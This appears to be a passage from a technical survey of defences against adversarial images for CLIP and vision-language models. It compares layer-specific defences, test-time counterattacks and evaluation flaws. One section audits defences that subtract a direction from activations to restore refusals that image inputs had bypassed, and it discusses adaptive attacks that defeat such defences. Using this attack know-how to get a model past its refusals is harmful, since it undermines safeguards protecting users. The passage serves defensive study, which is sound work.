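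The second-best depth also differs between the models. The "middle" of LLaVA-OneVision covers layers 16 to 24, three times as many layers as the search picked out. For Qwen2.5-VL, all three averages are well below 20.0%, the undefended model's lowest attack success in any test. Intervening at all seems to matter much more than the depth of the intervention.

### An audit of defences that subtract a direction

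Some simpler defences subtract a single direction from the activations at one layer of the language model. In July 2026, Yin, Bodin and colleagues compared several of these defences at three layers in each of five models, in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. They used harmful requests that each model refused as plain text but often answered when a picture was included.

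Their main candidate was the average effect of adding a picture. For each request, they subtracted the activation without a picture from the activation with a harmless picture, then averaged the normalised differences. The defence moves a new activation back along this average direction by as much as a harmless picture would have moved it. CARE subtracts each group's own mean before comparing variances, so it does not use this kind of constant shift to choose its directions.

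LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9% of the requests when they came with a picture. Subtracting the direction at layer 16 raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction of the same length left it at 15.9%. Across the 15 pairs, the chosen direction clearly beat the random one in 13, or in 11 after correcting for 15 comparisons. The control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have restored refusals, a possibility that remains open for NeuroShield-ViT.

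The benefit increased with depth in every model. The table gives the rise in the refusal rate in percentage points:

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.2 | 46.0 | 69.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.2 | 28.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3 | 23.1 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 6.2 | 52.1 | 79.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 29.2 | 68.8 | 70.2 |

These gaps are far larger than CARE's, and the best depth is different. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the audit's best layer for that model, layer 21, lies in the range where CARE did worst. One possible reason is that after a correction at an early layer, attention in the many later blocks can bring the picture's influence back. The amount subtracted also varies with depth, since it depends on how far a picture moves the activations at that layer. In a test with 40 prompts, doubling the amount at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised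 refusals from 32.5% to 72.5%, so part of the apparent effect of depth could come from differences in the amount subtracted.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on how one counts refusals. Yin and colleagues searched the start of each response for standard refusal phrases and found an average gain of 41 points. When a language model judged the responses instead, it also counted softer refusals and evasions as refusals. By that measure, the models refused 81–95% of the requests without the defence, which added only eight points on average. The chosen direction still beat the random one in 13 of the 15 pairs. A second run with a different mix of prompts also gave smaller gains, with 34.9% refusals at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B instead of 61.9%. In that run, Pixtral's middle layer did better than its late one.

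The best defence varied by model. Subtracting the image's average effect worked well on Pixtral and LLaVA-1.5, while using a direction specific to harmful images worked best on Qwen2-VL-2B. On Qwen2.5-VL, telling the model in words to ignore the image worked best.

Yin and colleagues also report that subtracting the picture's effect hardly changed accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions, with a worst loss of 2.6 points on the English set. That result may be unreliable, because another defence, which subtracts a direction learned from text-only refusals, matches its accuracy exactly in all 15 pairs on both the English and the Chinese-culture questions. The two directions were far from identical, so the 30 exact ties suggest that the researchers may have run one defence twice under different names.

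Each model family needed its own direction. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both use activations of 5,120 numbers, so a direction from one can be applied to the other. But the cosine similarity between their directions was at most 0.04, and neither restored refusals in the other model. Pixtral refused 70–90% of 20 requests with its own direction and 0–15% with LLaVA's. The two models may still handle pictures in the same way, because separately trained networks can store the same information along different axes. Their directions could therefore play the same role despite the low cosine similarity. A fairer test would translate between the two sets of axes before transferring the direction.

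The audit offers little guidance on pixel perturbations because its score counts refusals. If a model has mistaken a dog for a cat, correcting the error requires restoring the right features, and a refusal would not do that. The audit also did not include an adaptive attack. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the direction could look for a picture whose effect lies mostly outside it.

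## Why the studies point to different layers

Depending on the study, the part of an image encoder that matters most is the first block, the middle, the last three blocks, or all of them together. The studies also differ in almost everything else that could affect the answer:

| Study | Model | Aim of the attack | Budget | Quantity measured | Layers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues, measurement | ViT-Base, 12 blocks | Match another picture's final class token | No per-pixel limit | Similarity of clean and perturbed tokens | Last three blocks |
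| Islam and colleagues, repair | ViT-Base, 12 blocks | Not stated for this test | Not stated | Accuracy after suppressing neurons | First block |
| Nie and colleagues | CLIP, probably ViT-L/14 with 24 blocks | Raise the classification loss | 4/255 | Accuracy as robust parts replace ordinary ones | Patch embedding and first attention step |
| Kim and colleagues | Image encoders of three LVLMs | Turn one component away from its clean direction | 16/255, one pattern for all pictures | Shift in the language model's last hidden state, and share of answers changed | Values in the middle layers |
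| Zhang and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16, 12 blocks | Raise the classification loss | 1/255 | Accuracy with refiners in 1 to 12 blocks | All 12 on average, about four on ImageNet |

No two rows use the same combination of model, attack and measurement, so all of their findings could be correct. The largest stated attack budget is 16 times the smallest.

### Answers that follow from the set-up

The distortion in the first row peaks late largely because the attack targets the final class token. An attack on the classification loss should have a similar effect, because it succeeds only if it moves the last block's output far enough to change the predicted class. Almost any successful attack will therefore produce a large distortion in the last block's output, whichever blocks caused it.

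Kim and colleagues chose which layers to disturb, so their results show where a fixed pixel budget does the most damage. The best layer to attack isn't necessarily the best one to repair, because a defender has to deal with every effective route through the network, while an attacker needs only one. Every perturbation enters through the patch embedding, and no residual connection bypasses that step, so a defence applied at or before it, such as JPEG compression, acts on the whole distortion.

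A weight swap shows where adversarial fine-tuning changed the model. Training starts from existing weights and stops at a solution that works, though others may exist. If damping the first attention step lowers the loss enough, the later blocks may change little, even if they could also have provided robustness. The answer also depends on how researchers measure the change. For example, the ViTs that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned reached the right class earlier but had much the same sparse features.

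### Growth alone does not favour early repair

The growth of a distortion across layers does not by itself justify an early defence, although Islam and colleagues argue that a defence should act before small distortions have grown. Suppose the distortion has size 1 after the patch embedding and each block multiplies it by 1.3, so that it reaches 1.3¹² ≈ 23.3 after 12 blocks. A defence that halves it after block 1 leaves 0.65, which the other 11 blocks increase to 11.65. Halving it after block 12 also gives 11.65, because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

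Now suppose the defence can remove only a fixed amount, such as 0.5:

| Place of the repair | Distortion before | Distortion after | Final distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 14.3 |
| After block 6 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 20.9 |
| After block 12 | 23.3 | 22.8 | 22.8 |

Early repair now works much better because the 0.5 removed after block 1 would have grown to 9.0 by the end. The advantage comes from the limit on the size of the correction.

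Real defences may not face such a limit, because they can probably make larger changes where the features are larger. If clean features also grew by a factor of 1.3 per block, and the largest safe correction grew with them, depth would again make no difference. Early repair has an advantage only if distortion grows faster than the largest safe correction.

The network also amplifies errors introduced by a defence. If a correction after block 1 shifts clean pictures by 0.1, and that error grows at the same rate as the attack, it reaches 1.8 at the output. The same error introduced after block 12 stays at 0.1. In that case, a defender who cares mainly about clean accuracy might gain nothing by acting early. However, PGD searches for perturbations that grow especially fast, so accidental errors will probably grow more slowly. This difference in growth rates is a better argument for early repair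 than the attack's growth alone.

None of the studies in the table compared corrections of a fixed size at different depths. NeuroShield-ViT reduces its chosen activations to a fixed fraction of their values, which is closer to halving than to subtracting 0.5. Going by the example, depth should have little effect on such a defence. Islam and colleagues found a very large effect, so something else must explain their result.

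### Distortion that bypasses the repair

One candidate is the residual connection, which carries existing distortion past any repair made inside a block. After 12 blocks, the distortion in the token table is

Δh(12) = Δh(0) + ΔF(1) + ΔF(2) + … + ΔF(12)

where ΔF(k) is the distortion that block k adds. In the example, block 12 adds 5.4 to the 17.9 already there. Even a perfect repair of its output would leave 17.9, or 77% of the total. Perfect repairs to the outputs of the last three blocks would still leave 10.6. This fits the failure of NeuroShield-ViT when Islam and colleagues treated only the last layers.

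The same arithmetic applies to the early blocks. A perfect repair of block 1's output still leaves the distortion of 1 from the patch embedding, which the next 11 blocks increase to 17.9. When every block has the same growth factor, repairing one block's output removes the same share of the final distortion at any depth. The residual argument therefore explains why repairing a few blocks is not enough, but not why treating layer 0 alone worked so well. The early blocks would have to add an unusually large share of the distortion to explain that result. Islam and colleagues' similarity curves show no sign of this, since the class token diverged most in the last three blocks.

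Nie and colleagues' ablation of R-Adapt is the closest thing to a test. If the residual account is right, the input filter and the fixed anchor should each do much better with the other. A useful comparison is the robust accuracy that would result if the two components rescued pictures independently, allowing for the clean accuracy of each version:

| Dataset | Filter only | Anchor only | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
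|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 57.5% | 44.2% | 72% | 82.5% |
| Food101 | 30.3% | 16.3% | 39% | 71.3% |
| SUN397 | 27.9% | 17.6% | 38% | 58.2% |
| EuroSAT | 16.8% | 1.8% | 16% | 36.7% |

The combination beats the independent estimate by 10 to 33 points, as the residual account predicts. But any two partial corrections could show this pattern, wherever they act, because an image is classified correctly again only when the remaining distortion falls below some threshold, and two corrections that are each too weak may be enough together. Nie and colleagues ran the test only at the start of the network, and possibly on perturbations made for ordinary CLIP, so it cannot show whether a late correction would leave more distortion.

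### Telling late distortion from real image content

Late distortion may also be harder to recognise, because by the last blocks the network has turned the attack's fine patterns into semantic features. Any correction then has the same limit as NAP-Tuning's refiners, in that it cannot distinguish an attacked image of a dog from a real image of a cat once their tokens are nearly the same.

This explanation has two parts that need separate tests. Late distortion is large, so a defence might detect it easily but still be unable to recover the clean features. A researcher could test detection by training a small classifier at each depth to distinguish clean from attacked pictures, and recovery by training a network at each depth to predict the clean features. None of the studies in the table ran either test. Stevinson and colleagues' result with sparse autoencoders is weak evidence against the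 idea that late distortion is harder to reverse, since rewriting the activations rescued more pictures at layer 11 than at layer 2.

### RiFT and CLAT: critical layers in convolutional networks

Before these studies, researchers had looked for the layers most important to robustness mainly in convolutional networks. In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) took adversarially trained networks and changed one layer's weights in the most harmful way they could find, by up to 10% of the length of the weight vector. They then measured how much the loss on attacked images rose. In ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, changing a layer in the last of four stages cut robust accuracy by 53 points, to almost zero, while changing one in the second stage cut it by only 2.9 points.

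RiFT fine-tunes the least critical layer on clean images. It then mixes the old and new weights, choosing the mixture with the best clean accuracy among those that lose no more than 0.1 points of robust accuracy. For ResNet18, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.4% and robust accuracy stayed at about 53.6%.

When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the most critical layer instead, robust accuracy fell to 52.5%. This was a loss of about one point, compared with a possible 53 points for the same layer in the worst case. Even the one-point difference may be exaggerated, because a loss that large breaks the 0.1-point rule, so they evidently did not choose the mixture the same way for both layers.

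CLAT measures features instead of weights. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, first define the weakness of the features after layer i:

W(i) = (1/N(i)) · average of ( max over allowed δ of ‖F(i)(x + δ) − F(i)(x)‖ )

Here F(i)(x) is the output of layer i for picture x, and N(i) is how many numbers that output contains. The layer's criticality index is then

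C(i) = W(i) / W(i−1)

CLAT's index for a layer is the growth factor from the worked example. If every block multiplies the distortion by 1.3, every block has an index of 1.3, and the index gives CLAT no basis for choosing between them. The first layer has no predecessor, so Gopal and colleagues set its index to W(1). That number depends on the attack budget and the scale of the pixel values, so it is hard to compare with the ratios for later layers. This matters because the dispute is partly about whether the first layer is special.

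CLAT runs one PGD attack on the model's output and uses the result for every layer, because finding the worst perturbation for each layer would be slow. It then trains only the layers with the highest criticality indices, which hold less than 4% of the parameters, to reduce their feature distortion while keeping clean images correctly classified. The ranking changes as those layers improve, so CLAT recomputes it during training. Gopal and colleagues report gains of about two percentage points in both clean and robust accuracy. They also report that training the critical layers improved robustness more than training randomly chosen ones.

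### SAFER and SAFT: successors for vision transformers

*SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as CLAT, reports that CLAT and RiFT raised robust accuracy in convolutional networks but lowered it in vision transformers. The paper attributes the drop to transformers mixing several types of layer, such as attention and feed-forward layers, whose outputs are not directly comparable.

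SAFER therefore ranks layers by how steeply the loss on attacked pictures changes with their weights:

γ(i) ∝ sum over a batch of ‖∂L_adv / ∂w(i)‖

A high value means that small changes to the layer's weights have a large effect on the loss, which Gopal and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the training attacks. SAFER selects about 5% of the layers, trains them in a way that favours flatter regions of the loss, and repeats the selection every ten epochs. Gopal and colleagues report typical gains of around 5% in clean and robust accuracy, and up to 20% in some cases. The measure does not correct for layer size. If two layers have equally large gradients per weight, the one with four times as many weights scores twice as high, so the ranking may favour the large feed-forward matrices.

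RiFT and SAFER both measure how sensitive robustness is to a layer's weights but treat sensitive layers in opposite ways, so calling a layer "critical" isn't enough to determine whether a defence should change it. RiFT leaves these layers unchanged because changing them could destroy robustness, while SAFER trains them because they have the most room for improvement.

The most recent successor, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), selects individual weights. Its method, SAFT, adds up the size of each weight's gradient over one epoch of adversarial training, then trains only the 5% of weights with the largest totals. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ViT-Base trained this way reached 41.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 41.2% when every weight was trained. SAFT scored lower than full training on a smaller ViT (38.5% against 40.5%) and on Swin-B,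 a transformer that computes attention within local windows (33.2% against 35.9%).

Wang and colleagues ran a control that most layer studies lack, selecting the same number of weights in other ways. Under 20-step PGD, SAFT's accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 25.4% when they selected weights by their gradients on clean pictures and 11.9% when they selected them at random. The choice of weights clearly matters for training, but the results give little guidance about depth because the paper does not report how many of the selected weights are in each block. Wang and colleagues also left the patch embedding out of their search, although it produced the largest single gain in Nie and colleagues' weight swap.

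### Whether the critical layers stay the same

These groups found some concentration in every network they tested, but its location and strength varied. Zhu and colleagues found both critical and non-critical layers in three convolutional networks, but they describe the pattern inconsistently. In the main text, they write that the share of non-critical layers grows as tasks get harder and networks get smaller, while in the appendix they write that spare capacity shrinks under the same conditions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the top 5% of weights accounted for 68% of the total gradient in ViT-Base but only 43% in ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues found a strong peak in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5's encoder and only a slight one in Qwen2.5-VL's.

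The critical weights also change as a single network trains. Wang and colleagues found that different attacks selected largely the same weights, with overlaps of 83% to 92%. But after ten epochs of training, the new top 5% shared only 56% of its weights with the original selection, and this figure then stayed roughly constant. A map of critical layers may therefore describe one stage of training more than a permanent property of the architecture.

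Training can also fail in particular layers. In adversarial training with single-step attacks, a network sometimes learns to resist those attacks while losing nearly all its robustness to multi-step ones. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) traced this failure to the earlier layers, which changed sooner and more than the later ones. This is a good reason to monitor the early layers during such training, but it doesn't show that ordinary attacks do most of their damage there.

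### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A useful experiment would place the same correction at different depths of one model and attack each version directly. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) is a partial precedent in language models. It tested a defence with at most about 0.02% of the model's parameters at different layers. Avoiding very late layers improved robustness, especially against GCG, an attack that searches for harmful strings of text.

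For images, the model could be CLIP's ViT-B/16, with one correction at a time after blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12. The experiment would have four parts:

1. Run the clean and perturbed versions of each picture, and move the perturbed token table part of the way towards the clean one. In one series, remove half the distortion. In another, remove a fixed amount. Restoring the whole table would be uninformative, because the remaining blocks would then give the clean answer at any depth.
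2. Repeat both series, but correct only what the chosen block adds and leave the residual sum alone.
3. Train a refiner of the same size at each depth, without access to the clean picture, and tune each one to cost the same amount of clean accuracy.
4. Replace each correction with a random change of the same size.

The first two parts require the clean picture, so they can serve as measurements but not as defences. In every part, the researchers would test both new perturbations computed through the modified network and perturbations made for ordinary CLIP.

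The explanations predict different results:

- If limits on the size of the correction favour early repair, removing a fixed amount should work best after block 1, while removing half should work about equally well everywhere.
- If the residual sum is the main obstacle, correcting the whole table should work much better than correcting one block's contribution, even at the same depth.
- If late distortion is hard to distinguish from real content, the trained refiners should get worse with depth even where partial restoration with the clean picture still works.
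- If early repairs succeed mainly by disrupting perturbations made for another network, random changes should work nearly as well on those perturbations, and the advantage of block 1 should shrink or disappear under direct attack.

More than one of these explanations could be true. Running the experiment with both a classification attack and one that matches another picture's class token would show whether the best depth depends on the attacker's aim. Repeating it at 1/255, 4/255 and 16/255 would show whether that depth depends on the perturbation budget.

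## How layer-specific defences compare with others, and how well they have been tested

Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for treating particular layers rests mainly on practical advantages. A defence that leaves most of the encoder alone should preserve what CLIP learned in pre-training. It should also have fewer parameters to train, need less data and add little processing time per picture. But several recent defences target no layer and need no training. They alter the picture before CLIP classifies it, and they are the natural comparison.

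### Counterattacks on the picture

Test-time counterattacks (TTC), the defence in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, exploit what Xing, Zhao and Sebe call "false stability". When they added a little random noise to pictures, CLIP's vectors for the attacked ones moved less than its vectors for the clean ones. They attribute this to PGD following the pixel directions to which the encoder responds most strongly and ending at a point where noise in other directions has little effect.

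TTC measures this stability with the ratio

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f is the image encoder, x the incoming picture and n random noise of up to 4/255. If τ is 0.2 or more, TTC treats the picture as clean and classifies it with the noise still on it. If τ is lower, TTC runs PGD itself, looking for a perturbation δ of at most 4/255 that moves the vector as far as possible from f(x). This search needs no label, because its only aim is to get away from the place where the attacker left the picture. It takes two steps by default and five against stronger attacks.

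On CLIP's ViT-B/32, TTC raised average robust accuracy across 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. At 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 20.6%, and clean accuracy was 56.0%.

These averages hide a heavy loss on ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. A gain of nearly 11 points on EuroSAT partly offsets that loss in the average, but random noise alone produced the same gain. The robust average also includes 52.9% on PCAM, a two-class set of tissue samples on which guessing would score about 50%.

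Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, argue that TTC searches too narrow a range of perturbations. Their directional orthogonal counterattack (DOC) adds a random vector r, at right angles to the gradient g, to each step and carries over part of the previous direction:

d = g + λr

m(t) = μ · m(t−1) + (1 − μ) · d

The picture then moves by a fixed amount in the direction sign(m(t)). In the paper's tests at 4/255, DOC's accuracy was 31.0% under ten-step PGD and 58.3% on clean pictures, compared with 21.2% and 55.6% for TTC. Nearly all of the gain in robustness came from the new search direction. A revised stability test, which averages over several noisy copies of the picture, mainly improved clean accuracy.

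The paper describes that stability test inconsistently. According to its text, a vector that turns a lot under noise indicates an attack, which is the reverse of TTC's finding. But its formula makes the counterattack strongest when the vector turns little, as in TTC.

### Pulling the picture towards its blurred copy

TTC and DOC move a picture's vector away from its starting point without knowing where the right answer lies. Nie and colleagues supply a direction in contrastive spectral rectification (CSR), which uses their finding that attacks on CLIP depend on fine detail. CSR blurs the picture and compares the vectors of the blurred and original versions. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, it classifies the original unchanged. Otherwise it takes three gradient steps to increase

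cos( f(x + δ), f(x_low) ) − cos( f(x + δ), f(x) )

where x_low is the blurred picture. The first term pulls the vector towards that of the blurred picture, and the second pushes it away from the suspected attack. On six datasets of general objects, robust accuracy was 51.6% with the pull alone, 44.7% with the push alone and 69.8% with both.

Across all 16 datasets, CSR scored 58.1% on ViT-B/16 under ten-step PGD at 1/255, and clean accuracy fell only from 63.6% to 62.9%. At 4/255, its scores under 50-step APGD averaged about 52%.

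CSR works only when the attack alters fine detail. Nie and colleagues also tested it against an attack that shifts colours across the whole picture, which blurring does not remove. Against this attack, CSR's accuracy on ImageNet was 3.7%, barely above the 2.2% of undefended CLIP.

They timed several defences on one graphics card. CLIP alone took 3.4 milliseconds per picture. CSR took 4.2 milliseconds for a clean picture and 26.2 for an attacked one, while TTC took 33 to 35 for either. R-TPT, which tunes a text prompt for every incoming picture, took 176 milliseconds. Jiang and colleagues give no timings for DOC, but it is unlikely to be faster than two-step TTC because it needs four gradient steps plus the noisy copies.

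### Simplifying the features inside the encoder

*Robust Vision-Language Models via Tensor Decomposition* (Patel, Allie and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that also needs no training but does target particular layers. It replaces the features at a chosen layer with a low-rank approximation, which rebuilds a large table from a few patterns. In ViT-B/32, the token table for one picture has 50 rows and 768 columns, or 38,400 numbers. A rank-8 approximation describes it with eight patterns of 50 numbers and eight of 768, or 6,544 numbers. The approximation discards whatever those patterns cannot express, which Patel and colleagues expect to include much of the adversarial distortion.

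The defence then mixes the original features T with the approximation T̂:

T_final = αT + (1 − α)T̂

The best results came with α between 0.1 and 0.3, so the approximation replaces most of the original. Patel and colleagues tried three kinds of decomposition designed for tables with three or more dimensions, and Tensor Train did best. The third dimension is presumably the picture's position in a batch. If so, CLIP's features for one picture would depend slightly on the other pictures in the batch.

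Tensor Train was tested on image-text matching with CLIP under ten-step PGD at 8/255. Applying it to the normalisation layers of the last five blocks raised Recall@1, the share of queries for which CLIP ranks a correct match first, from 7.5% to 19.8% on Flickr30K and from 3.8% to 11.9% on MS-COCO. Applying it to only the final normalisation layer gave about 10.7% and 6.4%, respectively.

Treating late layers therefore helped here, whereas NeuroShield-ViT's treatment failed in the last layers. But Patel and colleagues report no results for early blocks alone, so these figures do not show that late layers are the best choice. They also do not report recall for clean pictures with the defence in place. This is a serious omission because the method discards most of the detail in the features, which might greatly reduce that recall.

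The five-layer version took 3.93 times as long as undefended CLIP. Treating one layer took 1.22 times as long, but recovered much less.

### What choosing a layer saves

Clean accuracy is the best measure of how much pre-trained knowledge a defence preserves. CSR and R-Adapt+ are fairly comparable because the same group tested both on ViT-L/14 with the same 16 datasets. CLIP's clean accuracy fell from 69.8% to 68.6% with CSR and to 67.0% with R-Adapt+. With perturbations limited to 1/255, CSR scored 64.6% under ten-step PGD and R-Adapt+ scored 63.1% under APGD, a somewhat different attack. R-Adapt+, which overrides one early layer, evidently preserved no more of CLIP's knowledge than CSR, which adjusts the picture. FARE, which retrains the whole encoder, lost more than 13 points of clean accuracy in the same group's tests, so leaving the weights unchanged seems to matter more than choosing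 a layer.

These defences train fewer parameters and need less data because they leave the encoder's weights unchanged. R-Adapt+ trains a table of about 263,000 numbers and needs far fewer images than fine-tuning a whole encoder. TTC, DOC and CSR train no parameters, and TTC's threshold was set using clean images. NAP-Tuning also leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, but its refiners probably have many times more parameters than R-Adapt+'s table.

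Speed is a more distinctive advantage of layer-specific defences. The corrections in NeuroShield-ViT and R-Adapt are fixed in advance and should take almost no extra time, while a counterattack must run the encoder forwards and backwards at every step. Tensor decomposition is an exception because it must solve a fitting problem for each batch.

Even this advantage may be small in practice. If 1% of incoming pictures were attacked, CSR would average about 4.4 milliseconds per picture, one millisecond more than CLIP alone. The gap would widen if many clean pictures failed CSR's blur test, or if someone sent attacked pictures in bulk to slow the service.

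### How a defence can look more robust than it is

An attack may fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, or because its gradients pointed nowhere useful.

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of eight before classification. A minute change to a pixel almost always rounds to the same value, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a harmful change. But a change of four steps out of 255 is enough to move any mid-range pixel to a neighbouring multiple, and an attacker who tries such changes without using gradients can still find harmful ones. The model's accuracy under PGD therefore looks excellent, even though the model may be almost as vulnerable as before.

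Randomness can have a similar effect. TTC and DOC both add fresh noise to each picture, so the gradient changes from run to run. If the useful part of the gradient has length 1 and the random part has length 10, the attacker gets mostly noise from a single run. Averaging 100 independent runs keeps the useful part and shrinks the random part to a length of about 1.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine recent defences relied on uninformative gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though the defences' creators had tried adaptive attacks of their own. A defence that passes one adaptive test may therefore still fail a more thorough one.

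A sound test of a layer-specific defence would include:

- **Gradients through the whole defence.** The attack has to account for every filter, threshold and correction as well as CLIP itself. Where a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the tester substitutes a smooth approximation.
- **Attacks on intermediate features.** A classification loss can give weak gradients even when the features are easy to disturb. If a defence acts at block 1, testers should also try to distort later layers, such as the middle-layer value vectors that Kim and colleagues targeted.
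- **Averaging over randomness.** Each attack step should use the average gradient over many runs of the defence, and the final score should also cover many runs.
- **Checks without gradients.** If Square Attack succeeds more often than PGD, then PGD's gradients are misleading.

A score that rises under a stronger attack is another warning sign, as it was with CARE. CSR averaged 58.1% under ten-step PGD at 1/255 but about 64% under 50-step PGD at 4/255, and the second figure is higher than its accuracy on clean images.

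### Attackers who do not know about the defence

Uninformative gradients don't affect most tests of CLIP's test-time defences, because researchers compute the perturbations on CLIP alone and then give the same attacked pictures to every defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this usual procedure and calls it a white-box test, though that term normally means the attacker knows everything, including the defence. The paper justifies the procedure by arguing that anyone can download CLIP, but outsiders may not know what a company has added to it. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which proposes a defence that adds noise suited to each picture, makes the same assumption.

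Such attackers exist, so stopping them has some value, but the resulting score depends on the defence staying secret. AdvPT, the text-prompt defence that preceded NAP-Tuning, had almost no robustness left once the attacker knew its prompt.

The procedure also makes comparisons with adversarial fine-tuning unfair. In the TTC experiments, the attacker knows the deployed model's weights but not how the image is changed at test time. FARE's defence is entirely in its weights, so it was attacked directly and scored 20.0% at 1/255, while TTC scored 39.2% against perturbations computed for undefended CLIP. Fu and Zhang list the same scores by dataset in their survey and conclude that training-free defences show stronger potential for robustness. The scores cannot support that conclusion, because the attacks on TTC did not take its defence into account.

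Xing, Zhao and Sebe acknowledge that adaptive attacks have defeated test-time defences for other models. They outline an adaptive attack against TTC in an appendix but report no results. In *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, other researchers later examined six recent test-time defences for CLIP and found that they fail under basic adaptive attacks. All six decide whether to intervene by using a measurement meant to separate clean pictures from attacked ones. An attacker who takes the measurement into account can undermine that decision. TTC, DOC and CSR each use a measurement of this kind, so the finding is a strong reason to doubt their scores, whether or not they were among the six.

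Some of the evidence is positive. *ATAC* (2025) describes a defence that uses altered copies of a picture to correct the picture's vector, and reports "nontrivial robustness" against adaptive attacks. The defence also exploits a flaw in untargeted gradient attacks, so its scores under standard attacks may overstate its robustness.

Some defences weaken even when the attacker knows nothing about them. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) describes TTC's robustness as limited under 100-step PGD, and *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing training-free defences degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. Both papers propose replacements, so the researchers had reason to stress the weaknesses of earlier methods.

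### What each defence faced

The first four defences in the table act at chosen layers, although the standard version of NAP-Tuning acts at every layer. The last three act on the image.

| Defence | Budget | Main attacks | Did the attacker know the defence? | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroShield-ViT | Not stated for FGSM and PGD; no per-pixel limit for IGO | FGSM, PGD, IGO | Not stated | About 200 attacked pictures per dataset |
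| R-Adapt | 1/255 to 4/255; 16/255 for chatbots | PGD, APGD, C&W, Square Attack, V-Attack | Not stated; scores suggest not | 16 datasets; 300 photographs for chatbots |
| NAP-Tuning | Mostly 1/255; up to 8/255 on Flowers | PGD, AutoAttack | Probably | 11 datasets |
| Tensor decomposition | 8/255 | Ten-step PGD | Apparently not | 3,000 image-text pairs; 1,000 for choosing settings |
| TTC | 1/255 and 4/255 | Ten-step PGD; C&W at 1/255 | No | 16 datasets |
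| DOC | 1/255 to 8/255 | PGD, C&W, AutoAttack | Apparently not | 16 datasets |
| CSR | 1/255 and 4/255; 16/255 for chatbots | PGD, APGD, V-Attack, patch and colour attacks | Not stated; scores suggest not | 16 datasets; 300 photographs for chatbots |

Testing on many images from 16 datasets leaves little random error, but if the attack does not account for the defence, the results may still measure only how well perturbations made for CLIP transfer to a modified version of it.

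### One method, scores from 4% to 53%

Papers on new defences often include FARE as a baseline, which makes it a useful check on whether their scores are comparable. At a nominal budget of 4/255, its average robust accuracy varies enormously:

| Source of the score | Encoder | Fine-tuning data | Attack | Clean | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | APGD with two losses, 100 steps each | 61.1% | 32.4% |
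| *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet | Ten-step PGD | 46.2% | 3.7% |
| *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 50-step APGD | 50.1% | about 48% |
| *What Makes VLMs Robust?* | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | APGD with one loss | 56.2% | 52.8% |

The encoder, the fine-tuning data and the attack all differ, and Schlarmann and colleagues averaged over 13 datasets instead of 16. A larger encoder may be more robust after the same training. TinyImageNet has only 200 classes of small images, so it probably prepares an encoder less well for other datasets than ImageNet does.

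Two of the papers also tested FARE on the same encoder, ViT-B/32, with the same 16 datasets and ten-step PGD at 1/255. Xing, Zhao and Sebe found 20.0% accuracy under attack and Nie and colleagues found 43.7%, a difference the encoder can't explain. Clean accuracies were 51.0% and 45.3% respectively, so the attack lowered FARE's accuracy by 31 points in the first paper and less than two in the second. Different fine-tuning could explain part of that gap, and perturbations reused from ordinary CLIP could explain the rest, as they could for R-Adapt.

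TTC's scores are also inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues tested it on ViT-B/32 with AutoAttack at 4/255, and it scored about 22%. Nie and colleagues tested it on ViT-B/16 with only the APGD part of AutoAttack, and its average score was close to zero. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack also lowered TTC's score slightly less than ten-step PGD did, although AutoAttack is meant to be the harder test.

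Ranking defences by scores from different papers is therefore pointless. FARE would rank above DOC on the figures from *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* but far below it on those from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. Even within one paper, a ranking means little unless each defence was tested against an attack computed through that defence.

### Which layer-specific defences have passed an adaptive test

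No layer-specific defence that changes how a model processes an image at test time has clearly passed a full adaptive test. NAP-Tuning has come closest, but Zhang and colleagues do not confirm that the attack followed gradients through its refiners.

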